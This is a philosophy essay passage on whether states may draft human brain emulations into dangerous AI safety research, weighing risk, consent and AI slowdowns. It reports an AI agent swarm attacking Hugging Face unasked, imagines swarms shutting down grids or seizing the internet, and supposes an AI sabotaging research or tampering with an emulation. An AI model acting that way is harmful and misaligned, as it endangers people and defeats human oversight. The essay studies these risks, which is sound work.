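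A government worried about AI would have reasons not to go that far. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel points out that treating AI systems that may or may not be persons as full equals would mean letting them vote, change jobs, reproduce and live without close monitoring. He warns that if there were many of them, their political influence could be enormous and unpredictable. Emulations of humans would have a better claim to be persons, but their numbers could cause the same problem. If a state made ten thousand copies of one gifted researcher and let them vote, it would add ten thousand voters who at first held the same opinions.

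A state that accepted this would still have to draft emulations on the same terms as everyone else. If it needed people for dangerous AI research, the law would have to cover human researchers with the same skills. A law that compelled emulations to serve but exempted their human colleagues would treat the emulations as lesser citizens, which would weaken the state's claim to their service.

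## Could the threat of AI catastrophe alone justify drafting emulations?

An emulation that has agreed to nothing and belongs to no community might still owe help to people who will otherwise die. The following invented case favours this argument as much as possible. A swarm of AI agents is shutting down power grids and hospitals around the world, and millions of people will die within weeks. Petra is an emulation of a dead engineer who designed the software the swarm is exploiting. She lives on a computer she owns, thinks a hundred times faster than a human engineer, and could probably stop the swarm in two days. The swarm might attack her while she works, so she would have a one in a thousand chance of dying. She refuses because she wants to finish a novel.

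It is hard to deny that a government may make Petra help. She is like the passer-by who won't lose a finger to save a drowning child, and it doesn't matter whether she is a citizen or whether anyone has ever protected her. Nobody else can do the work, so a lottery would be pointless. She would also be saving herself, since she too will die if the power fails. The danger is worse than most invasions, because a conquered country usually recovers, whereas a large enough AI catastrophe might leave no survivors.

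Petra's case is so clear partly because the threat is certain, her work will probably succeed, and the risk to her is small. She already has a life of her own, and the government didn't create the swarm. A real plan to draft emulations might have none of these advantages.

### How sure must a government be?

A government can usually see an invading army, but the evidence for an AI catastrophe is less direct, and informed people disagree about what it shows. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, cited this attack and AI's growing ability to build better AI as his reasons for wanting to slow the industry down. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet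 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that developers can make the risk of disaster very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that Anthropic's standards are far too low. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks Amodei wants to slow down to about 85, when the only safe choice is to stop. Others distrust the warnings themselves. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the Tech Trenches newsletter, traces them back to 2019 and points out that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning its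 latest delay made headlines.

European states train conscripts for wars that may never come but send them to the front only if war breaks out. By that standard, the disputed threat of AI catastrophe might justify training people for safety work but not making them risk their lives.

A defender of the draft can reply that soldiers can fight after an invasion starts, but safety research may be useless once an AI system is out of control, so a government that waited for certainty would wait too long. This is a good argument that the government may act on a probability, but it doesn't establish how low that probability can be.

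Multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the number of lives at stake gives the wrong answer. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill a billion people, and a research project would cut the chance from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. On average the project saves a million lives. If it uses a thousand emulations and half of them die, it saves two thousand lives for each death. But even if the project cut the chance by only one in a million, it would save a thousand lives on average, twice the number of emulations that die. Nobody can tell a project that reduces the risk by one in a million from a project that does nothing. If the catastrophe is big enough, this calculation would justify almost any experiment that its supporters believe will help.

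The government needs evidence that the research will probably work, as well as evidence of the threat. Jonas's exception for catastrophes covered an epidemic that was already spreading, where doctors could at least see what they were trying to stop.

### Would emulations arrive in time?

In Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, AI systems cause catastrophes in the late 2030s, and governments respond by banning more advanced ones. OpenMind doesn't try to emulate a human brain until 2080, so emulations play no part in ending the emergency. The story isn't a forecast, but Bradley and Saad think detailed human emulations may not be feasible for decades, if ever.

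The research Bradley and Saad cite explains their caution. Scientists have only recently begun to simulate the whole nervous system of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, and the simulations are imperfect and cover few of its behaviours. Their footnotes also cite a more encouraging result from 2021, when a supercomputer simulated resting activity in a model of the human cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons. The model wasn't a copy of a particular person's cerebellum, and it ran 600 times more slowly than a real one. At that speed, an emulated researcher would take about twenty months to live through one day. Computers have improved since then, but an emulation would have to run much faster than that to be useful in an emergency.

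The people building AI expect the danger much sooner. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that these companies think they could be close to automating AI research. Amodei hopes slowing down would give us "even an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability. If they are even roughly right, the danger will come before any emulations exist to draft, and human researchers will have to deal with it.

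Emulations could still arrive before advanced AI if AI takes decades longer than its developers expect. But then the government would have had decades to train human researchers and find volunteers, so it would be harder to show that it needed a draft.

The other possibility is that AI speeds up neuroscience so much that emulations arrive within a few years. An AI system that could do this could probably also do a great deal of safety research, so it is unclear why the government would need to force an emulation to do it. The best reason is that nobody would know whether to trust the AI system's research, and an emulated person could check it. But if the same system had helped to build the emulation, it might have tampered with it. The emulation would be a good check only if people could verify the emulation independently, which might take as long as checking the research.

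### Would enough emulations volunteer?

The necessity condition requires a government to make a serious effort to find volunteers before it compels anyone. Armies run short because each volunteer fills only one place, but a laboratory with one willing emulation could copy her thousands of times and ask each copy to serve. If most of them agreed, the laboratory would be unlikely to run short of volunteers for ordinary research.

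A shortage of volunteers is easier to imagine when only one particular mind will do, as with Petra. It could also arise when willing subjects would spoil the experiment. If researchers want to know how a human-like mind behaves when it is desperate to escape, a volunteer who can leave whenever she likes may not be desperate enough. But making someone desperate in order to watch what she does is among the worst things OpenMind does to Emma, and it is very close to what the Covenant forbids even in an emergency. That volunteers would be hard to find is partly a sign of how bad the experiment would be.

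Much safety research doesn't need emulations. Amodei calls today's AI models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Studying them may harm them too, since Bradley and Saad think their objections to Emma's treatment would also apply to near-term successors of current models if those systems have moral interests. But there is less reason to think that a current model has such interests than that a faithful emulation does. Bradley and Saad think one could reasonably put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more, and that it would be unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a person's below 1 per cent. They think even a 1 per cent chance would require OpenMind to justify what it did to her. If a government can learn the same thing from a system less likely to be a person, it should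 study that system first.

### Slowing AI down instead

A government could also reduce the danger by making AI developers wait. That is also compulsion, but it mostly costs companies money, whereas drafting emulations might cause deaths. If a state should raise taxes before it conscripts soldiers, it should also restrain AI companies before it conscripts emulations.

Developers have recently become more willing to slow down. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They thought competition made it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone. In September Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. According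 to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

Turning this into action has been harder. White reported two days later, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, that policymakers had given the idea a mixed reception. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* described how difficult it would be to get every developer to agree on a method. OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company complains that it did so at "a real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. It wants developers to prove that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each new capability threshold.

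On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow, and that he recommends 60 to 90 days. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

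Häggström considers the 14-day delay almost worthless. Even on the optimistic assumption that AI would need six more generations of models to reach the level that worries him, the delays would add up to only twelve weeks. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the training delay happened, and that the company kept releasing new models in September and November.

These criticisms suggest that the slowdown has been too small, but they don't help the case for a draft, because a measure that governments have barely tried hasn't failed. If Congress required a 90-day wait and developers moved abroad to avoid it, the case for more drastic measures would be stronger.

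A defender of the draft can object that slowing down doesn't solve any problem by itself, because someone still has to do the research. Amodei makes a similar point about earlier calls for a pause, which he thinks made little sense when nobody knew how to use the extra time. But extra time reduces the need for compulsion, since it lets a laboratory train more people, find more volunteers and design safer experiments. It would be strange to force an emulation to take a dangerous shortcut to meet a deadline that the government could move.

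### When the people who need help caused the danger

Suppose the company that built the swarm asks the government to draft Petra. The company's fault doesn't remove Petra's duty to the people in danger, just as a child in a burning house needs rescuing no matter who started the fire. But we would expect the person who started the fire to go in first if he could, and Fabre holds that people must bear greater burdens to repair wrongs they helped to cause. The company should therefore use its own money and staff, and shut down its other dangerous systems, before anyone forces Petra to take a risk.

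An AI developer may be trying to cure diseases, so it is more like the owner of a chemical plant that makes useful medicines and sometimes leaks poison than like an arsonist. The owner may be allowed to run the plant, but he can't expect the state to draft his neighbours to clean up every leak while he keeps the profits. If he could, he would have less reason to prevent leaks. Drafting emulations could hide the cost of careless AI development, much as Friedman thought conscription hides the cost of an army.

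Bradley and Saad give a related reason why a company can't claim self-defence. Most unsafe versions of Emma aren't yet threatening anyone, so if OpenMind destroyed them to protect humanity, it would be like assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could be dangerous if misused. And if Emma does become dangerous, it is because OpenMind created her, knowing the risk. The objection applies less to a government that had nothing to do with building the dangerous system, but it would apply to one that funded or encouraged it.

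#### The lesser evil

OpenMind could instead admit that it harms Emma and argue that the alternative would be worse. It could say that a less scrupulous company might build emulations first and treat them worse, that unsafe emulations might take power from humanity, or that delay might do civilisation more harm than Emma suffers. Bradley and Saad reply that many atrocities began with people harming outsiders for the sake of their own group, so we should start out sceptical of such claims. They also point out that in other areas of life we set an extremely high bar for harming some people to possibly benefit others.

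The defender should answer that the bar is high but can be met. Drafts also harm some people to protect others, and Petra's case seems to meet the bar easily. Bradley and Saad don't claim that nothing could justify harming an emulation. But OpenMind is a poor judge of whether its case meets the bar, because it makes money if the answer is yes. If this argument is to justify a draft, someone who doesn't profit from it should decide, and should hear from the emulation too.

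#### The race

The argument from competition also has what Bradley and Saad call a "perversely self-fulfilling character". If companies mistreat their emulations because they expect their rivals to do the same, together they create the pressure that each uses as its excuse. Bradley and Saad think the leading company has a special duty not to start such a race. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic hopes to lead other companies towards safer practices but encourages them to race by trying to stay ahead.

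The defender can say that some rivals won't respond to good behaviour. An invaded country can't stop an invasion by sending its own soldiers home, and an American company may be unable to influence a Chinese one. Bradley and Saad concede that the ethics of technological races are difficult. Whether the defender is right depends on what would happen if one side slowed down, and there is some evidence about this.

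Part of China's AI progress depends on America's. ChinaTalk estimates in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American developers' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Nobody has tried this, so these are only estimates, but they make it less plausible that a country must choose between forcing emulations into dangerous research and losing the AI race.

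### Minds that were never in the lottery

A government can defend a human draft by arguing that everyone stands to gain before the draw, as in the earlier example of the invaded country. Now suppose the same ten million people instead face a 5 per cent risk of death from an AI catastrophe. The government makes a thousand emulations to do research that cuts the risk to 1 per cent, but each emulation has a 50 per cent chance of dying.

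| | A citizen's risk of death | The emulation's risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| No research | 5% | None, because it doesn't exist |
| Research planned, nobody chosen yet | 1% | None, because it still doesn't exist |
| Research under way | 1% | 50% |

The emulation never gains from the plan. A conscript may have had a good chance of staying home while other people protected him, but the emulation had no such chance because its makers chose it before it existed.

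The citizens get all the protection and bear none of the research risk. Voters who might be drafted, or whose children might be, have a reason to ask whether a war is worth it. But when only emulations are drafted, voters would lose nothing if the emulations' risk rose from 50 to 90 per cent, so the selfish reasoning that supports the lottery would set no limit on what the government could do to the emulations.

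The defender could ask the emulation to imagine not knowing whether it will be a citizen or one of the thousand. From that position, it would choose the research, because there are ten million citizens and its chance of being one of the thousand is tiny. But it would also choose the research if all thousand emulations were certain to die. Like the lottery argument for conscripting humans, this argument would justify any sacrifice as long as few enough people make it. The emulation was also never in that position, whereas the citizens did face a draw.

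A government could give emulations a place in the lottery by drawing citizens' names and copying the people it drew. Suppose it could scan a thousand people harmlessly and make one copy of each. If each person scanned should expect an equal chance of waking as the original or as the copy, every citizen has a one in 20,000 chance of becoming a research subject. That is a good bet, and the copy could remember having taken it. But if the copy is a new person, it only remembers someone else taking that bet. The scanning methods now foreseeable would also kill the people drawn, and a fair lottery doesn't justify sending people to certain death.

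#### It would not otherwise exist

The defender's most natural reply is that the emulation would never have existed without the research. Nadia's laboratory could say this about her copies, and OpenMind could say it about Emma. OpenMind could add that it gives Emma large amounts of pleasure to make up for her suffering.

Bradley and Saad give three replies to the idea that pleasure could make up for wronging an emulation. First, companies probably wouldn't provide the pleasure. Farmers could give every cow a happy life before killing it, but most shoppers prefer cheaper meat. Second, benefits don't usually cancel wrongs. They quote Schwitzgebel, who points out that he can't excuse stealing $1,000 from a colleague by saying that he once helped her get a large pay rise. Third, a benefit to one emulation can't make up for a wrong to another, and OpenMind would probably create and destroy many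 versions of Emma before it made one with a good life.

The second answer seems the most important, though the comparison isn't exact. The colleague could have had her pay rise without the theft, while the emulation could not have had its life without the research plan. But that difference matters only if we are asking whether the government wronged the emulation by creating it. Once the emulation exists, the government can let it live without making it do the research. Suppose a government paid couples to have children so that it could draft them eighteen years later. The children might be very glad to be alive, but they would owe no more military service than anyone else their age.

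### A draft limited to small risks

If danger alone can justify compelling Petra, it can justify drafting other emulations in similar circumstances. The draft would cover emulations that already had lives of their own. The government could make them spend a few weeks checking software for weaknesses, or reviewing an AI system's research for signs of sabotage, if no one else could do it in time. The draft would also have to cover human experts, as a draft of citizens would.

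The limit on risk would have to apply to an emulation's whole service, because small risks add up. An emulation that faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of death every day for a year would have about a 31 per cent chance of dying. A laboratory shouldn't be able to hide this by resetting the emulation each night so that each day's risk looked like its first.

A limit on risk would have to cover more than death. An emulation could survive with damaged memories or in distress that nobody noticed, and Bradley and Saad warn that Emma may be open to harms that humans can't imagine. Nobody could honestly promise the first emulations that any experiment on their minds was low-risk, just as nobody could have promised it to the first six men who took TGN1412. A draft limited to small risks would therefore have to exclude research that altered an emulation's mind, at least until volunteers had shown that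 it was safe.

A draft limited to brief, safe work with a real chance of preventing a catastrophe would exclude almost everything that OpenMind did to Emma. It would also rarely be needed, because volunteers would be easiest to find for such work. The government would need to compel someone only when no willing emulation or human had the necessary skill.
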